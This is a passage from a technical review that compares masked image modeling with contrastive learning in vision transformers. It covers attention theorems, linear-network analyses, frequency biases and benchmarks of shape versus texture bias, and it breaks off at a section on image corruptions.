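*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies a ViT with one attention layer and one head on artificial images. Each image has $P$ patches, divided into several areas. Every patch in area $j$ has the same content, $z_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the area's visual feature and $z_j$ is a number that varies from image to image. The features of different areas are orthogonal, so one area's content can't substitute for another's.

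The "global" area has about $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, and each "local" area has about $P^{\kappa_s}$. The exponent $\kappa_c$ lies between 0.5005 and 1 and $\kappa_s$ between 0.001 and 0.5, so the global area is the largest once $P$ is large enough. Images come in several types, each with its own features and its own division into areas. The photograph of the cat could belong to a type whose global area has ginger fur in every patch and whose local areas are a lamp, a cushion and a plant.

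In the masked task, the program sets the content of the hidden patches to zero. The network then fills in hidden patch $p$ with a weighted sum of all the patches,

$$\hat{X}_p = \sum_q A_{pq} X_q,$$

where the weights are the attention of token $p$. This network can only blend content that is already in the image. To fill in a hidden plant patch, it has to attend to visible plant patches, and any attention to the cat mixes fur into the plant.

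In their Theorem 4.1, Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution. Let $\mathrm{Attn}_{p\to j}$ be the total attention that token $p$ gives to the visible patches of area $j$. If $p$ is a hidden patch in area $j$, then at the end of training

$$\left(1 - \mathrm{Attn}_{p \to j}\right)^2 \le O(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and $O(\varepsilon)$ means at most a constant multiple of it. Nearly all of the patch's attention goes to its own area, whether that area is global or local.

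The contrastive version averages the outputs of all the tokens into one vector per image. It makes two copies of an image by hiding random patches in each, and the loss is low when the two copies have similar vectors and other images have different ones. Let $\bar{a}_j$ be the share of attention that area $j$ receives, averaged over all tokens. If we ignore the hidden patches and set every $z_j$ to 1, the similarity of the two copies is $\sum_j \bar{a}_j^2$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when every token puts all its attention on the same area.

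That area turns out to be the global one. According to Theorem 4.4, every patch $p$, wherever it lies in the image, ends up with

$$1 - \mathrm{Attn}_{p \to 1} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(P)}$$

with high probability, where area 1 is the global area. The attention that goes anywhere else shrinks like an inverse power of the number of patches.

Attention settles on the cat because training starts from equal attention to all patches. As the largest area, the cat starts with the largest share of attention and receives the largest gradient, so its lead grows. The loss alone doesn't fully explain this choice, since the two copies would also match if every token attended to the plant, although all the patches of a very small area might be hidden.

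### An example with 196 patches

If a 224-pixel image is divided into 196 patches, with $\kappa_c = 0.9$, $\kappa_s = 0.3$ and the constants that the theory leaves open set to 1, the global area has $196^{0.9} \approx 116$ patches and each local area has $196^{0.3} \approx 5$. The remaining 80 or so patches have room for 16 local areas.

The similarity of the two contrastive copies would be $(116/196)^2 + 16\,(5/196)^2 \approx 0.36$ if every token attended to its own area, and 1 if every token attended to the cat. The contrastive loss therefore discourages own-area attention, which the masked loss requires. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much attention depends on the query. Here it is about 0.34 for own-area attention, if each token spreads its attention evenly over its area, and 0 for shared attention.

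Huang and colleagues summarize the imbalance between areas in what they call the information gap,

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c),$$

which is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$ in this example. It is easier to interpret as a ratio:

$$P^{\Delta} = \frac{\left(P^{\kappa_c}/P\right)^2}{P^{\kappa_s}/P},$$

the square of the global area's share of the image, divided by a local area's share.

Up to constants, the numerator and denominator of this fraction are the sizes of two gradients at the start of masked training. A hidden plant patch initially attends equally to all patches, so its first prediction is based mostly on the cat. Training can improve the prediction by lowering attention to the cat, with a gradient of about $(116/196)^2 \approx 0.35$, or by raising attention to the plant, with a gradient of about $5/196 \approx 0.026$. The first gradient is about 14 times as large, so the network learns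 to ignore the cat before its attention to the plant grows.

With $\kappa_c = 0.6$ and $\kappa_s = 0.5$, the global area has 24 patches, a local area has 14, and $\Delta = 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The two gradients are now about 0.015 and 0.071. Attention to the plant grows from the start, without the earlier phase.

Masked training ends with own-area attention in both examples. Contrastive training ends with global attention in both, since Theorem 4.4 also covers negative $\Delta$. The information gap therefore affects how masked training reaches its solution, but not the final attention pattern that either objective learns.

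### Do the theorems carry over to real ViTs?

The theorems describe what happens when the number of patches, $P$, is very large, but a standard ViT has only 196. For instance, the theorems allow the exponents $\kappa_c = 0.5005$ and $\kappa_s = 0.5$, which would give both areas about 14 patches in such a ViT. An image would need $2^{2000}$ patches for the global area to be twice as large as a local one. Under Theorem 4.4, all the attention still goes to the global area in this case, but only as $P$ goes to infinity. The example with 116 and 5 patches is much more favorable, but even there the theorem gives no figure for how complete the collapse should be.

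Theorem 4.1 concerns the attention of hidden patches, which SimMIM processes in its encoder but MAE processes only in its decoder. The theorem therefore describes SimMIM's encoder or MAE's decoder, although Huang and colleagues call their masked objective MAE. It agrees with the high NMI that Park and colleagues found in MAE's decoder, but it does not explain the attention of MAE's encoder.

Theorem 4.1 accounts for attention that depends on the query, but it doesn't imply that attention is short-range, because the patches of an area don't have to be adjacent. Two plants on opposite sides of the cat can form a single area, and a hidden patch in one plant would then attend to the other plant across the image.

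To check the pattern in real networks, Huang and colleagues examined the last layer of several ViT-B/16 networks on 152 images. They found the ten patches each token attended to most, then measured how much the positions of those patches differed between tokens. The positions differed more in MAE than in MoCo v3, DINO or a network trained on class labels. This supervised network has no contrastive loss and doesn't match pairs of views, yet its tokens also attend to similar places. This suggests that shared attention comes from having one target per image, as Park and colleagues proposed, rather than from contrast itself.

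The theory is weakest on shape. In these theorems, "global" content is whatever repeats over many patches, and Huang and colleagues give both shape and an animal's fur color as examples of global features. Identical content in 116 patches is more like a texture than an outline, since an outline changes direction from patch to patch. The proofs would be the same if the global content were only fur. They would also be the same for an image of a small cat on a large sofa, where every token would attend to the sofa. In Park and colleagues' attention maps, MoCo attends to the object, so something other than size must affect attention.

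The choice of augmentations is one possible cause. In the theory, the two contrastive copies of an image differ only in which patches are hidden, which Huang and colleagues compare to cropping. MoCo v3 also distorts color and sharpness. Ginger fur is a good cue in the theory, but randomly changing the colors of each crop makes it much less reliable, and training then favors other cues more. The theory can't predict which properties of the cat a real contrastive network will use, because every feature in it survives augmentation about equally well, except that small areas are easier to hide.

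### What each objective keeps in a linear network

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on augmentations and leaves out attention. It compares reconstruction with joint embedding, another name for view matching, in entirely linear networks. Such a network compresses an image to $k$ numbers, so it can keep only $k$ of the many directions in which images vary. One direction might be overall brightness, and another the strength of a particular wave.

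The reconstruction network minimizes the squared difference between the original image and its output for an augmented copy. The view-matching network minimizes the squared difference between its outputs for two augmented copies, under the constraint that its $k$ output features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Without the constraint, it could reduce the difference to zero by outputting zero for every image.

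Van Assel and colleagues solve both problems exactly, with matrix decompositions. The solutions become simple if the images and the augmentations vary along the same directions and the augmentations don't shift an image on average. Let $s_i$ be the variance of the images along direction $i$, and $a_i$ the extra variance that augmentation adds there. Each objective then keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores:

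$$\text{reconstruction:}\;\; \phi_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{s_i + a_i}}, \qquad \text{view matching:}\;\; \omega_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i + a_i}.$$

The view-matching score is the fraction of the variance that comes from differences between images rather than from augmentation, so it stays the same if both variances double. The reconstruction score also depends on scale, because $\phi_i^2 = s_i\,\omega_i$. Dropping a high-variance direction adds a lot to the squared error, even if that direction is useless for recognition.

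Suppose there is one useful direction, with $s = 4$ and $a = 1$. Its scores are $\phi = 1.79$ and $\omega = 0.8$. There is also one irrelevant direction, such as the lighting of the background, which the ordinary augmentations don't touch. An engineer can add random changes along it, with a standard deviation $\alpha$ times that of the irrelevant variation itself. Van Assel and colleagues call this alignment between the augmentation and the noise. If $k = 1$, the network learns the useful direction only when $\alpha$ is large enough:

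| Variance of the irrelevant direction | Reconstruction | View matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any $\alpha$ | $\alpha > 0.5$ |
| 100 | $\alpha > 5.5$ | $\alpha > 0.5$ |

When the irrelevant variation is weak, reconstruction leaves it out even without augmentation, because it contributes little to the error. View matching still needs a suitable augmentation, because a direction that no augmentation disturbs gets a perfect score of 1. When the irrelevant variation is strong, reconstruction needs augmentations eleven times as large as view matching does.

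Propositions 4.3 and 4.4 give the thresholds for any number of directions and an unlimited number of images. Corollary 4.5 shows that reconstruction has the lower threshold if all the irrelevant variances are small, and view matching has the lower threshold if they are all large. With a single useful direction, the boundary between small and large is the variance of that direction, which is 4 in the example. More training images can't make up for an $\alpha$ below the threshold in either method. In supervised learning, more images can make up for it, because images with the same label differ along the irrelevant direction, which shows that the direction doesn't matter.

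Linear models trained on handwritten digits with artificial noise behaved as the theory predicts. Among deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues found that MAE lost more accuracy than DINO on corrupted ImageNet-100 images. They interpret irrelevant variation in photographs mainly as background and argue that it is usually strong. That is plausible, but they didn't measure which directions in photographs are irrelevant or how much variance those directions have.

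These formulas can also be applied to spatial frequency, though Van Assel and colleagues don't do this. If augmentation adds the same variance in every direction, both scores rise with $s_i$, and the two objectives keep the same directions. In this linear setting, the objectives differ only because augmentations disturb some directions more than others. Random blurring changes fine waves much more than broad ones, so it lowers the view-matching score of high frequencies. Random changes in overall brightness disturb the lowest-frequency component, so they lower its score instead. A low-frequency bias in a contrastive network could therefore come from blurring, or from other distortions that alter fine detail, as much as from the contrastive loss.

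### Does MAE learn low frequencies or high ones?

Van Assel and colleagues write that reconstruction favors the features that explain most of the variance, and that it may favor textures and low-level details. These two descriptions conflict for photographs. Neighboring pixels are usually alike, so low spatial frequencies account for most of a photograph's variance and fine texture accounts for little.

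Park and colleagues found that masked networks favor high frequencies, which is the opposite of what squared error would lead us to expect from a masked autoencoder. Suppose a broad wave has a variance of 100 over a collection of images and a fine wave has a variance of 1. A network that predicts the broad wave perfectly and ignores the fine one has an average squared error of 1, while a network that does the reverse has an error of 100.

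Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, show that autoencoders learn high-variance directions first and low-variance directions much later. In the simplest case, where a single matrix learns to copy its input, each training step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − (learning rate × variance). With a learning rate of 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps along a direction of variance 1 and in about 690 steps along a direction of variance 0.01. They saw the same order in deep autoencoders.

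Low-variance directions in image data can be more useful for classification than high-variance ones. A convolutional network trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which together held 90% of the pixel variance. Accuracy was 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which held 20% of the variance. High-variance directions were well suited to classifying images without a background, such as handwritten digits, but became less suitable when the images had backgrounds, more classes or a higher resolution.

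Balestriero and LeCun write about variance rather than frequency, so equating low variance with high frequency is an inference, though a reasonable one for photographs. They found the finer part of the image more useful on TinyImageNet. If the inference holds, this fits poorly with Park and colleagues' explanation for linear probing, which attributes MoCo's higher accuracy to shape and identifies shape with low frequencies. Shape could still be the reason, because a crisp outline also depends on high frequencies, but then "low-frequency" is a poor description of what helps MoCo.

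Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, write that MAE concentrates on low-frequency correlations within an image. Their method, CAN, therefore adds a third task to contrastive learning and masked reconstruction, in which the network predicts random noise added to the visible patches. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but the image is weak at high ones, so the network has to separate noise from image mostly in the fine detail.

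Mishra and colleagues support their claim that MAE misses high frequencies by citing earlier work on autoencoders, and they don't measure MAE's frequencies. Their ablation is also weak evidence for the claim, because most of the accuracy gain came from using noise as an augmentation. Adding noise to the input without predicting it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 68.6%. From there, predicting the noise as well raised accuracy to 68.9% when the decoder received the noise level, but lowered it to 68.4% when it didn't.

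The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about MAE's output and the other is about its encoder. The output should be mostly low-frequency because fine detail, such as the individual hairs in a hidden patch, is hard to predict and contributes little to the squared error.

The blurred images from MAE's decoder aren't good evidence about how MAE reconstructs hidden patches, because Park and colleagues ran the decoder with no patches hidden. The decoder wasn't trained to reconstruct visible patches, and He and colleagues warn that its output for them is worse.

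To reconstruct the masked patches, the decoder needs information about the content and position of each visible patch, so the encoder has to produce distinct features for each one. These features can therefore differ sharply from one token to the next, even if they hold only the average color of each patch. A Fourier analysis of the features would show these differences as high frequencies, so the encoder can have high-frequency features even though its training task rewards low-frequency pixel content.

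A real encoder may well use fine detail too, because high-frequency input can help predict low-frequency output. For example, single hairs at the edge of a visible patch are a strong hint that the next patch is ginger, even if no hair appears in the prediction. Only tests that change the pixels can show whether MAE depends on such detail.

Balestriero and LeCun give two further reasons not to infer the encoder's features from the loss. First, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one with reconstruction alone and one with an added classification loss. Networks with the same reconstruction error could differ in classification accuracy, from about 50% to almost 90%. Second, they show that masking the input changes which features a linear network learns from reconstruction, whereas adding Gaussian noise doesn't. Masking made the features more useful for classification on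 CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. On images of handwritten Arabic digits, where high-variance features were already useful, most forms of masking made them less useful. MAE therefore may not learn its features in the same order as a plain autoencoder.

The explanation also depends on the prediction target. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a version of MAE that predicts normalized pixels, computed by subtracting each hidden patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the patch's average brightness from the task, and with it much of the image's low-frequency content. Dividing by the standard deviation gives faint patterns the same weight as strong ones.

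For example, one patch might have half its pixels at a brightness of 90 and half at 110, while another has half at 199 and half at 201. A network that predicts only the average of each patch has a mean squared error of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. After normalization, both patches contain only −1s and 1s, and predicting the average gives an error of 1 on each. The faint pattern, perhaps the weave of the sofa, now counts as much as the strong one. Broader waves still tend to dominate within a patch, but the variance argument is considerably weaker for this version of MAE.

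Normalization raised fine-tuning accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4% and linear probing accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. Keeping only the largest principal components of each patch, which removes fine detail, lowered both. Both results suggest that detail in the target helps somewhat, although the differences are small and normalization also changes the relative weight of the patches. He and colleagues compared these targets only by accuracy. Measuring the encoder's frequencies under each target would test the variance argument fairly directly, since the network and the masking would stay the same and only the frequencies that the loss rewards would change.

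## Do contrastive models use shape and masked models texture?

A researcher who wants to know whether a network recognizes a cat by its outline or its fur has to change one and leave the other alone. Attention maps and feature frequencies can't show which cue the network uses, because it can attend to the whole cat and still identify it by the fur. Park and colleagues therefore tested MoCo v3 and SimMIM on images with altered textures and found that MoCo v3 relied more on shape than SimMIM did. But the usual score for such tests is a ratio, which doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue, and masked models can locate objects quite well in images with every texture replaced.

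### The cue-conflict test

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another. For example, it can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce a cat's outline filled with wrinkled gray skin. People mostly call such an image a cat, but the convolutional networks in the study mostly called it an elephant.

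Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how the test works. It has 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 shape images and 48 texture images. Every image has one correct answer by shape and another by texture. If a network gives the shape answer $n_s$ times and the texture answer $n_t$ times, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

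Suppose a network classifies 240 of the images by shape, 560 by texture, and the other 480 as something that matches neither. Its shape bias is 240/800 = 0.30, because the calculation excludes the last 480 images.

### MoCo v3 and SimMIM on stylized images

Park and colleagues tested MoCo v3 and SimMIM with linear probing on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures also come from style transfer, and compared them with a ViT trained on class labels. MoCo v3 relied more on shape than the supervised ViT did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. After fine-tuning, MoCo v3 still relied more on shape than SimMIM, but the gap was much smaller. They plot both results but don't give a number for either gap.

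Park and colleagues also describe contrastive learning as robust to texture changes and MIM as vulnerable to them. That is a claim about accuracy, and under linear probing SimMIM is already twenty points less accurate than the contrastive network on ordinary ImageNet photographs. SimMIM would probably do worse on altered photographs even if both networks used the same cues.

After fine-tuning, the two networks score within a point of each other on ordinary photographs, which makes the comparison fairer. But fine-tuning on a million labels also changes both networks, so the smaller gap could mean that pretraining made little difference to the cues they use, or that supervised training removed most of a large difference.

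The test also covers only one network of each kind. SimMIM is an awkward representative of masked image modeling because its last layers also act as a decoder. It would have been useful to test MAE too.

### What the ratio leaves out

Two networks can have the same shape bias although one is far better at recognizing shapes. Here are four invented results on the 1,280 images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
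|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 560 | 480 | 0.30 |
| B | 24 | 56 | 1,200 | 0.30 |
| C | 240 | 240 | 800 | 0.50 |
| Random guessing | 80 | 80 | 1,120 | 0.50 |

A recognizes ten times as many shapes as B. C recognizes no more shapes than A, but has a higher shape bias because it is worse at recognizing texture. Kim and colleagues raise both objections to the shape-bias ratio.

Random guessing among 16 categories matches the shape and the texture equally often, each on one image in 16, giving a shape bias of 0.5. A texture-biased network that gets worse at everything will therefore tend to move toward 0.5, even if it hasn't learned to use shape more. This may partly explain what happened when Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of ResNets' weights from 32 bits to 2. The networks' accuracy fell while their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On a benchmark that scored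 the two cues separately, the same networks became less sensitive to both.

The score also depends on which answers count. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test counts only the classes that belong to its own categories. If a network's first choice for the cat with elephant skin is "armadillo" and its second is "elephant", the test records "elephant".

For a group of convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues found that average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when all 1,000 classes were allowed. With the restricted list, it was 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Dividing shape accuracy by the sum of the two gives the same networks, on the same images, a shape bias of 0.16 with all classes and 0.40 with the restricted list.

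### Are the two cues equally easy to recognize?

A preference for one cue means little if the other is hard to recognize, as it is in some cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is no longer recognizable. They also asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

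Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticize style transfer for spreading the new texture over the background as well as the object. In the example, elephant skin would fill the whole picture, while the cat's outline takes up a small part of it. The transferred texture can also carry color and bits of contour. In the human part of the experiment, participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape.

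Kim and colleagues also compared how accurately networks recognize the shapes in cue-conflict images with how accurately they recognize edge drawings and filled silhouettes. Accuracy on cue-conflict shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings and not with accuracy on silhouettes. A network could therefore have a high shape bias by using short stretches of contour, which are local, and crisp contours need high spatial frequencies. So even a clear shape bias on stylized images wouldn't establish that a contrastive network uses global, low-frequency information.

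### Separate images for shape and texture

Shape and texture can also be tested in separate images. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, make two versions of each photograph. For the shape version, they let color spread along edges but very little across them, so an orange cat on a sofa becomes a smooth orange area with its outline intact. For the texture version, they divide the image into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the photograph, which produces a jumble of fur and sofa cloth.

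They measure a network's accuracy on the shape versions, $Q_S$, and on the texture versions, $Q_T$. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, so they divide each accuracy by its average over all the networks tested, $\bar{Q}_S$ or $\bar{Q}_T$:

$$S_{\mathrm{cd}} = \frac{Q_S/\bar{Q}_S}{Q_S/\bar{Q}_S + Q_T/\bar{Q}_T}.$$

Across 43 classification networks, the ranking by this score was close to the ranking by cue-conflict shape bias, with a rank correlation of 0.905. So the older test does pick up a difference between networks that survives a change of images. Both scores are ratios, though, and the separate accuracies are more informative:

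| Network | Shape images (%) | Texture images (%) | $S_{\mathrm{cd}}$ | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 78.2 | 97.4 | 0.544 | 0.486 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 69.9 | 93.1 | 0.528 | 0.455 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 0.611 | 0.564 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.6 | 84.8 | 0.363 | 0.181 |

CLIP has a clearly higher shape bias than BEiT by both measures, yet they are almost equally accurate on the shape images. The difference comes nearly all from CLIP's lower accuracy on texture. (CLIP also had the harder job, because it had to match images to category names without any training on ImageNet labels.)

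A network can score above 0.5 and still do better with texture than with shape, because its score depends on which other networks are tested. BEiT is far more accurate on the texture images, but its $S_{\mathrm{cd}}$ is 0.544 because the average network is even weaker on the shape images. The averages work out to about 57% for shape and 85% for texture.

BEiT, a masked model, is more accurate here than the supervised ViT on both kinds of image and has a slightly higher cue-conflict shape bias. In Park and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, SimMIM relied less on shape than a supervised ViT did. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because BEiT must have learned from labels to classify these images, and Heinert and colleagues used existing networks without matching their training. Still, a classifier pretrained with masked image modeling can evidently use shape well.

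Kim and colleagues go further and replace the images, the categories and the score. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. With 300 images per category, it is about five times the size of the cue-conflict set. People also agree much more on what its images contain, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

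Instead of counting correct answers, they find the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its classes. Sensitivity to shape is the average of one over that position,

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the position for shape image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. Three images with the correct label in first, second and hundredth place would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. Sensitivity to texture works the same way. Kim and colleagues still compute a preference, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but report the sensitivities next to it.

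Kim and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s pretrained with view matching: DINO, MoCo v3 and a later version of SimCLR. On the cue-conflict images, the three didn't differ significantly in shape preference from a supervised ResNet-50 trained with random cropping alone ($p = 0.68$). On REFINED-BIAS, they had a stronger shape preference than the supervised network ($p = 0.009$), which agrees with Park and colleagues' claim that contrastive models use shape. Their claim that masked models use texture remains open, because Kim and colleagues tested no masked networks.

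Even the claim that contrastive models use shape needs some caution. Kim and colleagues expected view matching to increase shape preference, and they present the benchmark's agreement with such expectations as evidence that the benchmark works, so the same result isn't fully independent confirmation of the claim. The models are also convolutional networks, and their contrastive training used stronger image distortions than the baseline's training did. Those distortions can affect shape bias by themselves.

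### Taking one cue away

Researchers can also remove or weaken a cue and measure how much a network's performance drops. Burgert and colleagues did this with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles destroys its global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the curve of an ear. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, reduces texture, and converting the picture to grayscale removes color.

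Twenty people and a range of networks classified the pictures. The people saw each one for a fifth of a second and chose from a grid of written category names, which avoids the problem with silhouettes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each classifier's own accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
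|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The basic ResNet-50 loses about a fifth of its accuracy when they smooth the surfaces in the images, and almost three quarters when they shuffle small tiles. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture loses far less accuracy from shuffling, and its loss is close to the ViT's. Both ResNets were trained on labels, so models can differ greatly in how much they depend on shape even when their training objectives belong to the same family.

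The comparison between cues is less reliable because Burgert and colleagues removed more shape than texture. By their measurements, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This may explain part of the greater damage from shuffling. Comparing two classifiers on the same altered images avoids the problem, although Heinert and colleagues suspect that tile shuffling is a less meaningful test for ViTs, which handle it unusually well.

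Burgert and colleagues measure reliance on shape and texture separately instead of as a ratio, so a network that is poor with both isn't mistaken for one with a balanced preference. But a small drop in performance when one cue is removed doesn't show that the network makes no use of that cue. A network that can recognize a cat from either its outline or its fur will perform almost as well when only one of them is removed. The study doesn't compare view-matching ViTs with masked ones, so it challenges the method behind Park and colleagues' claim without testing the claim itself.

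### Finding the object without its texture

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) does include both families. It studies the ability to tell an object (the "figure") from its background (the "ground"), which is more basic than naming the object. The study covers 25 pretrained ViTs in two sizes, ViT-B and ViT-L.

The training images are photographs with one main object and a mask that marks it. Each patch counts as figure or ground, and patches that contain some of both drop out. For every layer of every frozen network, a linear probe learns to estimate the probability that a patch belongs to the figure,

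$$P(\text{figure}) = \sigma(w^{\top} f + b),$$

where $f$ is the patch's feature vector, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer whose probe does best on separate validation photographs represents the network.

The test uses photographs held out from training, keeping their masks but filling the object and background with random textures or flat colors. In some versions, a straight line divides the object into two differently filled parts. The probe gets no further training, so it would fail if it had learned to associate fur with the object and woven cloth with the background.

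For most networks, it didn't. These are the accuracies for five of the ViT-Bs, together with a simple rule that receives the exact outlines of the regions and picks the figure by area:

| Network | Photographs (%) | Textures replaced (%) | Surrounded shapes (%) | Convex regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 97.9 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 64.4 |
| DINO | 97.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 67.2 |
| BEiT | 97.8 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 |
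| DeiT III (supervised) | 97.9 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 60.4 |
| AugReg (supervised) | 97.2 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 60.8 |
| Area rule | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 54.8 |

MAE loses only two points when the textures change, and DINO loses between three and four. But the area rule beats DINO on the altered photographs, so a network could do quite well by grouping similar patches and classifying the groups by size, without representing shape in any finer detail. The last two columns come from artificial images designed to make such rules fail. In one set, the background surrounds a random shape. In the other, a curve divides the image, and the convex side should be the figure.

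All 25 networks beat the simple rules on surrounded shapes. Most also favored the convex side, though much less strongly. Probes on untrained networks did far worse on photographs, so the ability comes from training rather than the ViT design. The networks showed no clear preference for symmetric regions, and the evidence on parallel outlines was mixed.

The study describes masked models as the strongest group overall and supervised object-recognition models as the weakest. On the photographs with replaced textures, average accuracy is 95.8% for the eight masked networks, 95.9% for six trained on images and text, 95.1% for five self-distilled networks and 90.8% for six supervised ones. The masked networks differ significantly from the supervised ones ($p = 0.030$ after correction for multiple comparisons), but not from the self-distilled ones ($p = 1.000$). Training with labels doesn't necessarily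 lower accuracy, since the supervised DeiT III scores about as well as DINO. The other supervised networks have trouble mainly with flat colors and less with unfamiliar textures.

The "masked" group is also mixed. EVA-02 reconstructs features from CLIP, which learned from captions. BEiT-3 trained on masked text and masked images, then on ImageNet labels. The BEiT network had also been fine-tuned on labels. MAE, with two networks, is the only purely masked method. With replaced textures, its ViT-L scores 94.7%, below the 95.9% of its smaller version. EVA-02 and BEiT-3 have the two highest scores among all 25 networks.

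*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* says in its introduction that the pretraining task has no clear influence, but its later analysis finds significant differences between tasks. For comparing view matching with masking, the introduction's conclusion is more reliable. The paper's five self-distilled networks all come from the DINO series, and it tests no contrastive network trained on images alone, such as MoCo v3.

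These results do count against Park and colleagues' inference that masked networks may struggle to recognize whole objects and shapes because their attention is local. MAE's patches carry good information about which region is the object, even when the object's surface gives no clue. This fits Walmer and colleagues' finding that some of MAE's attention heads pick out the object in a photograph.

### Encoding shape and classifying by texture

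A network can encode shape in its patches and still classify by texture, because it may use shape only to locate the object. In the picture of a cat filled with elephant skin, a probe could label every patch inside the outline as part of the figure. Those patches all contain elephant skin, so a classifier that concentrated on them would answer "elephant". Attention that traces an object's outline, as MoCo v3's does, could also select which texture to classify in this way.

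The outline also depends on how the patches that show the figure are arranged, and a summary of the image can lose this arrangement. Suppose a cat in one image and an elephant in another each cover 60 of the 196 patches, and a feature equals 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. The feature's average over the image is 0.31 for both animals. To tell them apart by shape, later layers would have to compare the positions of the animal's patches before the averaging.

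Even if the summary does contain the object's shape, a classifier may give it little weight. Take a network whose summary has just two numbers. The outline contributes +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and the texture contributes +3 for a cat and −3 for an elephant. Both are perfectly reliable in ordinary photographs. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent will weight them in the ratio 1 to 3, because the texture number is three times as large:

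- An ordinary cat scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, which is positive, so the answer is "cat".
- A cat with elephant skin scores 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, so the answer is "elephant".
- A cat with no texture at all scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, so the answer is "cat" again.

This classifier has a shape bias of zero in a cue-conflict test, yet it loses no accuracy when texture is removed. A probe trained to identify the outline would do so without error. The three kinds of test can therefore produce different results for the same network without any of them being wrong.

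In the figure-ground study, the probe trained on photographs identifies the convex region from MAE's ViT-B features with 64.4% accuracy, while a new probe trained directly on figure-ground images reaches 91.9%. MAE's features therefore contain most of the information needed to find the convex side, but the photograph-trained probe makes little use of it. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that convolutional networks similarly contain shape features in their deeper layers that they don't consistently use to classify.

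Networks with different objectives may also encode texture similarly. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) examined which textures lie close together in a network's features in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer that learns to generate images, largely agreed with one another, while the convolutional network VGG-19 agreed with them much less on simple textures. None of these is a masked model, but networks trained with generative and view-matching objectives placed much the same textures close together.

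If MoCo v3 and SimMIM also encode both cues, the difference that Park and colleagues found would lie mainly in which cue a linear classifier can use more easily. Fine-tuning can change that, which would explain why the gap shrank so much.

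## What do frequency biases predict for noise, blur and contrast?

If masked-image-modeling transformers depend on high frequencies and contrastive ones on low frequencies, the two should fail on different image corruptions. Simple arithmetic gives a clear prediction for noise, a slightly less certain one for blur and a weak one for contrast.

### Two bands and three corruptions

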